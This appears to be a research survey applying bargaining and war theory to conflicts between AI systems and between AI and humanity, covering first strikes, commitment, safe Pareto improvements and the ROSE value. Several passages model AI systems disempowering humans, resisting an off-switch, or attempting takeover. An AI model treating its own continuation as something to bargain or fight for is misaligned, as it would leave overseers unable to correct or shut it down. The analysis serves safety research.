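An agreement is safe if it gives each party at least its strike payoff. The non-interference outcome has to pass a harder test, because the parties reach it only after talks have failed. It is credible only if each prefers going home to striking:

30 ≥ 100pA − 10 and 20 ≥ 100pB − 10.

| Chance of success, A and B | Strike payoffs | Divisions that deter both | Is 55/45 safe? | Is non-interference credible? |
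|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 60, 50 | None | No | No |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 60, 30 | A gets 60 to 70 | No | No |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 40, 40 | A gets 40 to 60 | Yes | No |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 30, 20 | A gets 30 to 80 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the strike payoffs add up to 110, so 100 units can't satisfy both systems. A wins 70 per cent of the time if it strikes first, but only 40 per cent if B does. This 30-point advantage of surprise is worth 30 units, more than the 20 that the two attacks would cost. A safe division exists only when the advantage is worth no more than the combined costs, which here means that pA and pB add up to at most 1.2.

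When each side has an even chance of winning, neither has a reason to break the 55/45 deal, because both get more from it than the 40 they would expect from striking. But if the talks failed, each would strike, since 40 is more than either would have at home, so non-interference would not hold. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 10 no matter who started it, both would expect 40 from a fight. The Nash solution from (40, 40) is an even split, which gives B a reason to reject the non-interference baseline.

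Non-interference becomes credible only when A's attacks have at most a 40 per cent chance of success and B's at most 30 per cent. This requires a large advantage for the defender. At these limits, B wins 60 per cent of the time when A attacks, but only 30 per cent when B attacks.

The test is this hard to pass because the winner gets 100 units, while the two hold only 50 between them. At even odds, a fight leaves them with a combined 80 units on average, compared with 50 if both went home. A prize of 100 makes sense only if the winner can do alone everything the two could have done together. If the winner got only the 50 units the two already hold, each side's payoff from striking at even odds would be 15, and both would go home. The thresholds would rise to 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

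If striking first neither helps nor hurts, pA and pB add up to 1, and both systems can prefer non-interference only if the prize is at most 70 units. That is the 50 units they hold between them plus the 20 that two attacks would use up. Whether non-interference is credible may therefore depend as much on how useful the loser would have been as on either side's weapons.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of safe deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. The advantages could well be greater between AI systems, since an attack through an unknown software flaw works only until the target finds the flaw.

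### Underpaying the stronger party

As in the models of arming, a rule that ignores strength can leave a party better off fighting. This happens in the second row of the table, where any division that gives A between 60 and 70 is safe but the non-interference baseline gives A only 55.

The baseline can also give B too little. If B's strike would succeed 60 per cent of the time, its strike payoff is 50, which is more than the 45 it gets from the baseline. The 55/45 split is safe only while A's chance of success is at most 65 per cent and B's is at most 55 per cent.

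Two flexible bargainers would probably not fight over this. In the second row, B would get 40 if it raised A's share to 60, but it expects only 20 if A attacks and the fight also reduces B's payoff by 10. B should therefore abandon the baseline once it sees that A is serious. An attack is more likely if B's developer has built it to refuse any other division, or if B mistakes A's warning for a bluff. A commitment to non-interference as a rule for dividing gains can then cause the attack that non-interference was supposed to prevent.

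### When one side is growing

A safe division may not stay safe if the odds of winning a fight change. Suppose A and B can together produce 100 units a year for three years. A fight in the first year would decide who gets all 300 units, and each side would lose 30 units by fighting. Each side has a 50% chance of winning in the first year, but A's chance rises to 90% from the second year on.

B expects 120 if it strikes in the first year. If it waits, it will no longer have a credible threat, because fighting for the last two years' output would cost it 30 for an expected gain of 20. A could then demand all of that output. B would therefore do better to strike even if A gave it all 100 units in the first year. Both would prefer to divide the output 55/45 in all three years, which would give A 165 and B 135, but A can't bind itself to keep to that split once it is stronger.

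In Fearon's version, the parties bargain over a fixed annual output for ever, and the growing party, A, makes all the demands. B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and from next year on, and c is the cost of war to B as a fraction of one year's output. The discount factor δ measures how much a party values next year's payoffs relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9 and war would cost B a full year's output, B attacks when A's chance of winning will rise next year from 50 to 57 per cent. If B could make demands of its own, it would take a larger shift for B to attack.

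The weakening party may strike even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it expects to have to accept worse terms in peacetime. Fearon thinks this partly explains why German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914. They expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't convincingly promise that it wouldn't.

A guarantee of non-interference would help if it lasted. If secure defences were certain to be in place from the second year on, A could no longer get more by threatening to fight. The split would remain 55/45, and B would get 135 by waiting.

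But A might also become more productive. If its own fallback rose from 30 to 50 a year while joint output stayed at 100, the Nash solution would give B only 35 in each of the last two years. B would then get 115 by waiting, less than the 120 it expects from an attack. A could prevent the attack by giving B slightly more than 5 extra units in the first year. By contrast, when A's ability to attack was growing, even giving B all of the first year's output would not have prevented an attack.

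A growing party can also avoid an attack by limiting its strength or transferring some of it. Fearon gives the example of classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. Transfers work less well when the thing transferred is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

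### When strength is hidden

Suppose that A can make B one offer to divide 100 units, but doesn't know how strong B is. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is weak and expects 20 from a strike, and a 40 per cent chance that B is strong and expects 40. If A offers 40, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A gets 60. If A offers only 20, a weak B accepts and A gets 80. A strong B attacks with an even chance of winning, which leaves A with 40 on average after its losses from the war. The low offer is worth 64 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

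B can't remove the risk just by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that, in a model of this kind, talk doesn't change the demand or the risk of war if it has no direct effect on either side's payoffs. The other side can learn more from costly signals, such as mobilising troops. But these signals often work because they create a real risk of war, which a party unwilling to fight would avoid.

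A non-interference baseline helps here if both systems keep to 55/45. A can't gamble on a low offer, B gets more than its strike payoff whether it is weak or strong, and B has no reason to exaggerate its strength. This advantage disappears if B's strike payoff might be above 45, because A then can't tell whether the agreed split is safe.

A side can also lose an advantage by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had, but it couldn't prove its strength without exposing the plans its chances depended on. An AI system that had found a flaw in another's defences would have the same difficulty, because the other system could fix the flaw once it was revealed.

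The tests show when war is possible, but are less useful for predicting particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Would people and AI systems go to war?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI systems with goals that conflict with ours and power roughly equal to ours. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong, even if both sides acted rationally.

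The odds of victory would be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to turn a multiple-choice test score into a chance of winning, and there would be no earlier wars between people and AI systems to learn from. Goldstein recognises that this uncertainty alone wouldn't make the two sides disagree, since both could be equally uncertain. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and many people to be overconfident because they think of AI systems as tools.

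He also expects AI systems to keep gaining power, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more computing power and data and AI systems help build better ones. Some compromises would also shift power, such as letting an AI system improve itself a little, which strengthens it, or having it accept an off-switch, which weakens it. Each side may therefore refuse a concession that would be harmless if the other could promise not to exploit it.

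Goldstein's other concern is that a war would be hard to limit. He draws on Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies can stop at a conspicuous line without discussing it, because each expects the other to stop there. Coastlines and the ban on nuclear weapons are examples. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

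Similar lines could also stop the boundary-by-boundary escalation that Nesov suggested. Goldstein proposes clearer lines, for example by separating civilian from military AI systems or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast those capabilities grow.

This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how likely war is. Parts of it are weaker when two AI systems bargain with each other, because they may estimate odds in similar ways, particularly if their training was similar, and each may have weights and data centres to protect. But the argument about power applies at least as strongly, because one developer could release a much stronger system while the other's stayed the same.

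### Trade as a reason for restraint

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make restraint advantageous. They begin with a game between humanity and an AI system that has different goals. Each can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
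|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The combined payoff is highest when both sides ignore each other, but non-interference fails the second test because attacking a side that ignores you yields 5,000, while ignoring it yields 3,000. Attacking is also the better response to an attack, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000. The threat of legal punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

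A law against deleting or reprogramming AI systems may not be enough to make people leave them alone. Salib and Goldstein model such a law by supposing that people still make an AI work for them but treat it less badly. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

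But this result is sensitive to the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will respect its rights, since every improvement in its treatment makes them worse off. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they have another reason to attack while they can.

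Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attacker could destroy the courts. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing power. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking.

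This result depends on the players expecting many future exchanges. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If there is a chance e that trade ends after each exchange, the expected value of continuing is 3/e, which exceeds 5,000 only when e is below 0.06 per cent. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, future trade would be worth 3,000 even with no limit on the number of exchanges, and attacking would be worth more.

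Fear of attack can also undo the arrangement, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a party should trade only if it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below about 0.1 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, it can tolerate a risk of up to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous, which would make trade the safer choice, but this is a prediction about the economy that the game does not establish.

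They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. Suppose each side needed the other to maintain its computers or run its industries, and so would gain only 2,500 from a surprise attack. Ignoring the other would be the best response to being ignored, and non-interference would pass the test even without new contracts. Each side would still have to think the risk of being attacked was below one in three. If only people depended on the AI, the AI would still gain 5,000 by attacking, and people who expected this would attack too. The dependence therefore has to be mutual, and it may not last if AI systems learn to run their own power plants and factories.

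Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. These findings concern people, who don't usually expect a trading partner to become many times more powerful than they are.

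Trade protects agreements better than it protects the non-interference outcome. If all trade ended, both sides would be back in the original game, where attacking pays better than not attacking. But if one negotiation failed while thousands of other contracts continued, both would have a good reason to leave each other alone. Non-interference may therefore be credible as the outcome of a failed negotiation when the two sides bargain over many small deals, even though it wouldn't be if they bargained over one large deal.

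### The record of states since 1945

States have tried something like a general guarantee of non-interference. Under the territorial integrity norm, they are not supposed to take one another's land by force. Earlier studies credited this norm with sharply reducing conquest after 1945 and nearly ending it after 1975.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses more complete data on attempted conquests and finds a smaller change. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it.

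Both tests can miss this kind of attack because they consider only all-out strikes. Suppose A's chance of winning an all-out attack is 0.4 and B's is 0.25, giving them strike payoffs of 30 and 15. Non-interference passes the test because neither would start a war from (30, 20). But A could seize 5 of B's units while losing little. B would then have 15 left, the same as its expected payoff from a war, so it would accept the loss. The fallbacks would now be (35, 15), and the Nash solution would give A 60 instead of 55.

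Fearon's model has the same feature. One state, A, changes the status quo, and the other, B, must accept the change or fight, so A takes as much as it can without provoking a war. B's threat of all-out war protects most of what B holds, but A can still take a few units. If each seizure also makes A stronger, A can later take more.

A first strike may have motives other than material gain. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of the land can't explain most seizures since 1945. They think states often take territory to be seen taking it, often because of military officers' career ambitions. An AI system might likewise seize something of little use to its owner if its training had rewarded visible gains.

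The record gives some reason to hope that a norm can make large attacks rare, although nuclear weapons and trade may also have helped prevent them. It gives less reason to expect that a norm will stop small attacks. A guarantee can protect B's last 5 units only if B or someone else would impose a penalty for taking them, such as cancelling a contract or taking back an equal amount.

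## Theory of commitment: binding AI systems to leave each other alone

Many first-strike problems arise because the parties can't make binding promises. AI systems might be better than states at making them. A system could, for example, hand a negotiation to a subagent that has to follow instructions the other side can audit. But the same ability would let the system bind itself to a threat, so it could make non-interference either easier or harder to secure.

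### Non-interference as a policy

Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI systems that bargain over a contested resource. Each credibly tells the other what it demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the systems divide the resource accordingly. If they are not, as when one system has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and the other for 70, each does what it said it would do if talks failed.

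Each system makes these choices with a program, a procedure whose output can depend on the other system's program. One program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on half and fight over any disagreement. The systems choose their programs in an earlier phase, which lasts until each knows which program the other has committed to.

In this model each system chooses whether to interfere, so the disagreement point depends on both choices. In the earlier example, A could give up 5 units to destroy 20 of B's, and B could give up 5 to destroy 10 of A's. If only A promises not to interfere, B can still carry out its threat. A breakdown then leaves A with 20 and B with 15, and the Nash solution gives A 52.5 instead of the 55 it would get if both promised.

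The promise is also harder to verify than a threat. A can make a threat credible by showing that it would take one particular action, but to make non-interference credible it has to show that it would take none of the many actions that could harm B. And if most talks succeed, neither side gets much evidence of how the other behaves when talks fail. DiGiovanni suggests that interpretability tools, which examine an AI system's internal workings, might make commitments verifiable. But the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information.

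### Why timing matters

A commitment can influence the other system only if that system hasn't yet committed itself, so each side has a reason to commit early. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

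Waiting to see the other side's program would avoid this, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that it can lead the other side to demand more. If B looks at A's program before choosing its own, A can take this as a sign that B means to adapt to A's demand, so A has a reason to write a program that demands more from anyone who looks first. B faces the same problem if it commits to lowering its demand whenever the two demands clash, because A then has a reason to demand more from programs that back down. B may therefore prefer to commit without looking and accept some risk of conflict.

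System A can also prevent itself from learning about system B's commitments. If B knows that A can't see an aggressive commitment, B has less to gain by making one. But B might do the same thing for the same reason, and both could then make commitments without seeing the other's.

DiGiovanni doubts that highly capable systems will reason alike and so arrive at compatible demands, because two systems can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the problem or in which evidence they find important. Past behaviour may not help them coordinate much either, if earlier negotiations had much lower stakes. These are reasons coordination could fail, but they don't establish how often it would.

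Commitments can be partial. A commenter on the bargaining model imagines two parties who each insist on 51 per cent and destroy part of the other's share if they get less. With the commenter's penalties, each ends up with 47 per cent. This is much better than a war, but the settlement includes a small amount of mutual harm.

A policy for failed talks determines how much A and B lose when their demands clash, but it doesn't make those demands compatible. If each locks in a demand for 60 of the 100 units, A gets 30 and B gets 20 under non-interference, or 15 and −5 if both carry out their threats.

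### Leaving alone those who do the same

B could make its promise conditional. If talks fail, it leaves A alone provided that A has committed to the same policy, and otherwise it carries out its threat. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a similar program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

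The policy produces the non-interference outcome of (30, 20) when it faces a copy of itself. To recognize a copy, A and B would each have to check that the other's program follows an agreed template. Requiring identical code would be too strict, since A and B hold different resources and even a trivial difference would count as a mismatch.

The conditional policy solves a problem from the earlier calculations, in which both systems could keep their threats although both would do better without them. If talks break down by accident 30 per cent of the time, A expects 46.5 if both threaten and 47.5 if neither does, while B expects 26.5 and 37.5. An unconditional promise from B doesn't help, because A could then expect 51.25 by threatening a peaceful opponent, an option the conditional policy removes.

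Two copies can still fail to agree. Non-interference makes failed talks less harmful, but it may also make them more common, because each copy loses less when its demand is refused. Suppose that under non-interference B can have 45 for certain, or can demand 60 and fall back to 20 if A refuses. Demanding 60 gives B more on average if the chance that A accepts is above 62.5 per cent. Under mutual threats, B can have 40 for certain, or can demand 55 and fall back to −5. The chance that A accepts must then be above 75 per cent to justify demanding the same extra 15.

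The policy works against a committed threatener only if it can still affect the choice to threaten and the threatener would lose from an exchange of threats. Leaving accidental breakdowns aside, suppose A holds the policy and B is deciding whether to bind itself to an attack. B would get 40 by binding itself and 45 by adopting the policy, so it does better with the policy. If the roles are reversed, A would get 60 by threatening and 55 by adopting the policy, so B's policy doesn't deter it. The policy still limits B's loss, because B's counter-threat gets it 40 instead of the 37.5 it would get without one. But if talks under these threats fail, B also has to spend 5 units on an attack that can no longer influence A.

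*A system that B can't read* presents a harder choice. If B treats every such system as a threatener, two systems that both hold the policy but can't verify it will attack each other when talks fail. If B assumes that such systems aren't threateners, a threatener has a reason to make itself unreadable. The threatener would lose some leverage, since a threat does little to change the split if B can't tell whether it is real. But it could still prepare a first strike, and B would have given up its deterrent.

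B might not need to read A's code to check some promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach the other players can detect by observation. One kind, which the paper calls disarmament, is a promise not to take certain actions. A promise not to destroy B's data centres would be detectable in this way, but a promise not to copy B's weights might not, since B may never notice the copying. Detecting a breach afterwards also does little to protect B from an attack that leaves it unable to respond.

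### Safe Pareto improvements

With a safe Pareto improvement, by contrast, the parties keep bargaining as they would have and agree only to make failure less harmful. The change must leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two sides that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each side's odds match its odds of winning the war. In the earlier fight over 100 units at even odds, a lottery would raise each side's expected payoff from 40, after losses from fighting, to 50.

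DiGiovanni and colleagues build such changes from *renegotiation programs*. Each program contains a default strategy. When two programs interact, they compute what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both insist, renegotiation programs could let them settle on the third slot instead.

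The third slot gives each principal exactly the payoff that the paper's main result guarantees, which is what that principal would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting someone else. Both efficient slots give each principal at least 1. Under the main result, each party has reason to use a strategy that secures at least its guaranteed payoff when both use such strategies, even if they disagree about what is fair.

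A loses nothing by offering B a fallback that is no better for B than giving in completely. B would have no more reason than before to hold out, and both sides would avoid the worst outcomes.

How much this protects a system depends on what it would get if it gave in completely. If A and B can divide 100 units in any way, A's best outcome leaves B with nothing, so B's guaranteed minimum is 0. That is only slightly better than the −5 it gets when both carry out their threats. But if A can use only 65 units, as in the original example, every efficient outcome gives B at least the 35 that A can't use. If talks fail, the guarantee then leaves A with the 15 it would have had anyway and B with 35, which is more than the 20 B gets by being left alone.

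Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, list the conditions for this result. The parties must commit independently, every commitment must be credible, and everyone must know all the possible strategies and payoffs. Each party must also believe that offering a fallback won't make the other side bargain harder.

Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in the argument for that last condition. The published program offers the fallback to anyone who uses a suitable renegotiation program, even one that has become more aggressive in response to the offer, so a party loses little by becoming more aggressive. The proposed fix would withdraw the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it. In the 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni says this fix looks straightforward but still needs a formal check.

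Even a successful repair would leave some gaps. A party might base its demands on crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more if it does. Unpublished work by DiGiovanni and colleagues suggests that the argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but they have yet to check this precisely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which runs the research agenda, reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that very limited capacity is holding back progress.

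A party might also raise its demands from the start because it expects failure to be mild. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that would rule this out. The party's demand must be the same as if the other side had refused to take part, or the same as if the party had known about that refusal beforehand. A system that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the target didn't originally care about, raise the same question.

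Safe Pareto improvements preserve the gains from threats. If A's threats would have won it a 60/40 split, A still gets 60. A safe Pareto improvement is therefore easier for A to accept than a non-interference baseline, which would reduce its share to 55.

A and B can combine the two ideas, much as in the earlier deal where B compensated A for giving up its threats. They could divide the gains 60/40 but leave each other alone if talks break down. Both would then lose less in a breakdown, and neither would be worse off if talks succeed.

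The arrangement survives only if A can verify that B's demands haven't changed, and if the attack becomes possible again when they have. Otherwise, B might have no reason to keep conceding 60 once the threat of attack that led to that split is gone. The 2024 guarantee doesn't cover this case either. An A that hoped to demand 90 would refuse to offer B a fallback of 20, because B would then rather let the talks fail than accept 10.

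The outcome of failed talks may still be very bad. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one system demands half of the influence over a successor's values, while the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. Under their renegotiation programs, the device is not triggered, but both systems try to take over by ordinary means.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's ROSE value is meant to remove the reward for threats by changing how the parties divide the gains. It is an alternative to Kalai and Kalai's CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, which rewards the ability to harm the other side.

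*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces this weakness to the assumption that having more options can never leave a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A sensible driver swerves if the other car never had a steering wheel, but if it has one, they can demand that the other driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, you might pay someone who can't avoid harming you, but not want to pay someone who could choose not to. A rule that resists threats therefore has to give up this assumption.

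ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction. One player moves first and assumes that the other will respond selfishly. It offers to pay the second player just enough to choose the response with the highest combined payoff instead, and it picks the action that lets it keep the most after this payment. The second player guarantees the first that amount. In return, both players do whatever produces the highest combined payoff overall, and the second player keeps the rest. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

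Write M for the most the two can produce together. Let SA be the most A can secure by moving first, and SB the most B can. For each of A's actions, one takes the highest total that B's response could produce and subtracts the most B could get for itself. SA is the largest of these differences. A's ROSE value is then

(M + SA − SB) / 2.

Suppose A holds 30, B holds 20, and they can pay each other. Each can also provide a service that costs it 5 and is worth 30 to the other. If both provide their services, their total is 100. If A moves first, it withholds its own service and pays B 5 to provide B's, which leaves A with 55 and B with 20. B then offers to guarantee A's 55 if A also provides its service, and keeps the remaining 45. The split is the same if B moves first.

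Now suppose A gets a button that destroys 20 of B's units without losing A any of its own. If A presses it, the highest possible total falls by 20, but so does the most B could get for itself. The difference is still 55, so A gains nothing from the button. Diffractor proves that, in general, nobody's ROSE value changes if every player gets buttons that destroy any amount of the others' utility without reducing their own.

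The next table compares the two rules when only A can do harm, with A's payoff listed first. A non-interference baseline would give 55/45 in every row.

| What A can do to B | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55, 45 | 55, 45 |
| Destroy 20 units | 65, 35 | 55, 45 |
| Destroy 20 units unless B provides its service for free | 65, 35 | 57.5, 42.5 |
| Spend 4 units to take 10 | 63, 37 | 61, 39 |

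The third row is a *conditional threat*, which the ROSE value doesn't fully resist. If A moves first, B gets nothing by withholding its service and 15 by providing it for free. A no longer has to pay B to cooperate, so A can secure 60 instead of 55. A gains only the payment it avoids, so a button that destroyed 1,000 units would gain A nothing extra. But subtler conditional threats could do better. Diffractor suspects that if both sides became good enough at them, the result would be like tossing a coin to decide who gets everything. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids this problem, though much work on it remained.

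The last row shows that the ROSE value also rewards harm that is profitable in itself. A would gain 6 units from the raid without a deal, and its share rises by 6. A ROSE agreement therefore doesn't amount to non-interference when one side can gain by taking from the other.

Another objection is that the rule may protect buyers too well. Suppose a baker has already made a loaf and will throw it away if it isn't sold. A customer values it at $4. Under the CoCo value the baker gets $2, but under the ROSE value the customer pays only a cent, because the baker gains nothing by throwing the loaf away. If they negotiate before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, the customer pays $1.01, so the baker still makes almost no profit. Refusing to sell is a normal way to get a good price, but here the rule treats it almost like a threat to destroy the bread.

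The problem is less severe when both sides have something to offer. A and B each profit because the other needs their service, so both end up well above 30 and 20. But an AI system with only one thing to sell might prefer a non-interference baseline, which lets it withhold its work and share the gains.

When A and B can't pay each other freely, several agreements can also satisfy the definition of the ROSE value, and A and B may prefer different ones. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which to choose, and expects each round to leave less to argue about. But Diffractor isn't sure what the fallback should be in those rounds, and hasn't proved that an agreement of this kind always exists.

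To use the rule, both parties must know the payoffs and accept the result. Like a non-interference baseline, the rule also requires secure defences or a binding policy to control what happens if talks fail.

B also needs a way to resist excessive demands without losing most deals. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that parties with different ideas of fairness accept an unfair offer only some of the time, just rarely enough that the other party doesn't gain by making it. Macé and colleagues relate their guarantee to this proposal, and Diffractor also uses it.

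Suppose B thinks A should get 55, but A demands 60. If failed talks lead to non-interference, which leaves A with 30, B can accept the demand slightly less than five times in six, and A then expects slightly less than 55. If both sides would instead carry out their threats, leaving A with 15, B can accept almost eight times in nine. B then refuses less often, but loses 45 units each time instead of 20. On average, B loses about 3.3 units by resisting A's demand under non-interference and 5 under threats.

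## Experiments with people

Most of the theory so far assumes that each party works out what every outcome is worth and cares only about its own payoff. Economists have tested parts of it by paying people to bargain. Whether the results apply to AI systems depends on why people depart from the predictions.

### How far fallbacks shift the split

When two parties can divide a sum freely, the Nash solution shifts the split by half a unit for each unit of change in either fallback. In one test of this prediction, people who knew the sum and both fallbacks bargained against changing opponents. The experimenters drew new, unequal fallbacks at random each round. People responded to both fallbacks, but only about half as much as the theory predicts.

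The weak response appeared both when the two sides named their demands at the same time and when they bargained more freely. It persisted in later rounds and under moderate changes in the stakes. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff can explain it, but risk aversion can't.

If A and B behaved this way, the ten-unit difference between their fallbacks of 30 and 20 would shift 2.5 units to A instead of 5, for a split of 52.5/47.5. Exchanging threats, which widens the difference to 20, would gain A another 2.5 units instead of 5. Weapons built before the talks would also gain their builder about half as much in the bargaining.

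Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, found a similar but somewhat stronger response. They recruited 742 US online workers for three versions of a game in which pairs had a minute to divide 100 tokens by sending each other offers. The rules excluded an exact 50–50 split so people would have to bargain. In the baseline version, each person received a known fallback if talks failed. When a deal created gains, an extra token of fallback raised a person's share by about a third of a token, or two thirds of the predicted amount.

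With fallbacks of 30 and 60, the Nash solution gives 35 and 65. The actual deals averaged about 40 and 60, so the person with the smaller fallback took almost the whole gain. About 18 per cent of these negotiations failed, compared with 5 per cent when both fallbacks were 30 and there was much more to gain.

### When failed talks lead to a fight

Another experiment, with 144 students at the University of Virginia, tested whether the odds of winning a fight affect demands in the same way. One player demanded part of $10, and the other could accept or make a counter-demand on a reduced sum of $9. If the first player rejected the counter-demand, a ten-sided die decided who got the $9, and both players paid $2 for the fight.

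The first player's chance of winning was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. If both players are self-interested and reason backwards from the last step, the first should demand $1, $3, $5 or $7 respectively, and the second should accept. Actual demands rose less steeply, and about a quarter of negotiations ended in a fight, whether the odds were close or lopsided. The rate of fighting fell from about 30 per cent in the first five rounds to 22 per cent in the last five.

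The experimenters could explain much of this without assuming that people cared about fairness. In their model, people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when two options are close in value. When fitted to the later rounds, the model produced opening demands that rose from $4.77 to $8.05 as the odds improved, only about half the predicted rise of $6. But it produced too few fights. To match the observed number, the experimenters had to assume that people valued a fight at about a dollar more than its expected payoff. People may have enjoyed the gamble, or the chance to punish a bad offer.

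Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, asked whether unequal strength makes fights more likely or only makes settlements more unequal. In their main comparison, 288 people in Munich each played 30 rounds for a prize of 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If talks failed, both players spent points on a contest, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total effort. A unit of effort cost one player 4 points and the other 5 in the nearly equal version, and 2 and 7 points in the very unequal one.

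Some pairs received a proposed split, which was the Nash solution measured from the expected payoffs of a fight. If either player rejected it, they usually fought. Other pairs named their demands at the same time and fought if the demands exceeded the prize. Every pair could do better by agreeing, yet many fought:

| Fighting strengths | Fights after a proposed split | Fights after free demands |
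|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 33.6% | 26.9% |
| Very unequal | 35.9% | 53.2% |

With free demands, unequal strength doubled the rate of conflict. Two thirds of all demands were for half the prize when the players were nearly equal, which made agreement easy, but only 13 per cent were when the players were very unequal. Giving the very unequal players the Nash solution as a non-binding suggestion hardly helped, since 51.2 per cent of pairs still fought. They probably still disagreed about what the stronger player deserved.

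In the unequal pairs that agreed, the stronger player got 312 points on average and the weaker one 178, whereas the Nash solution would have given them 427 and 122. The stronger players would have done slightly better by fighting, which earned them 318.5 on average. Moving from nearly equal to very unequal strength widened the gap between the two shares by only about 54 per cent of the predicted amount. Changes to peaceful fallbacks also had about half the predicted effect, but the 54 per cent figure leaves out the pairs that fought.

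One control treatment is a fairly direct test of a rule that ignores strength. Herbst and colleagues offered very unequal pairs a split of 305 and 244, which they had calculated for nearly equal pairs. The stronger player could expect about 333 from a fight. Stronger players rejected this proposal 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent when the proposal reflected their strength. Consistent with the models of first strikes, a baseline that gives the stronger party less than it could expect from fighting therefore seems to cause fights, although stronger players still accepted the proposal more than half the time.

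People also rejected splits that were clearly better for them than fighting. In nearly equal pairs, the slightly stronger player refused an equal division 35 per cent of the time, although it gave them about 275 points and a fight was worth about 169. Herbst and colleagues suggest that people care about doing better than their opponent. If so, giving everyone more than they would get from a fight is not enough to ensure that people accept a division.

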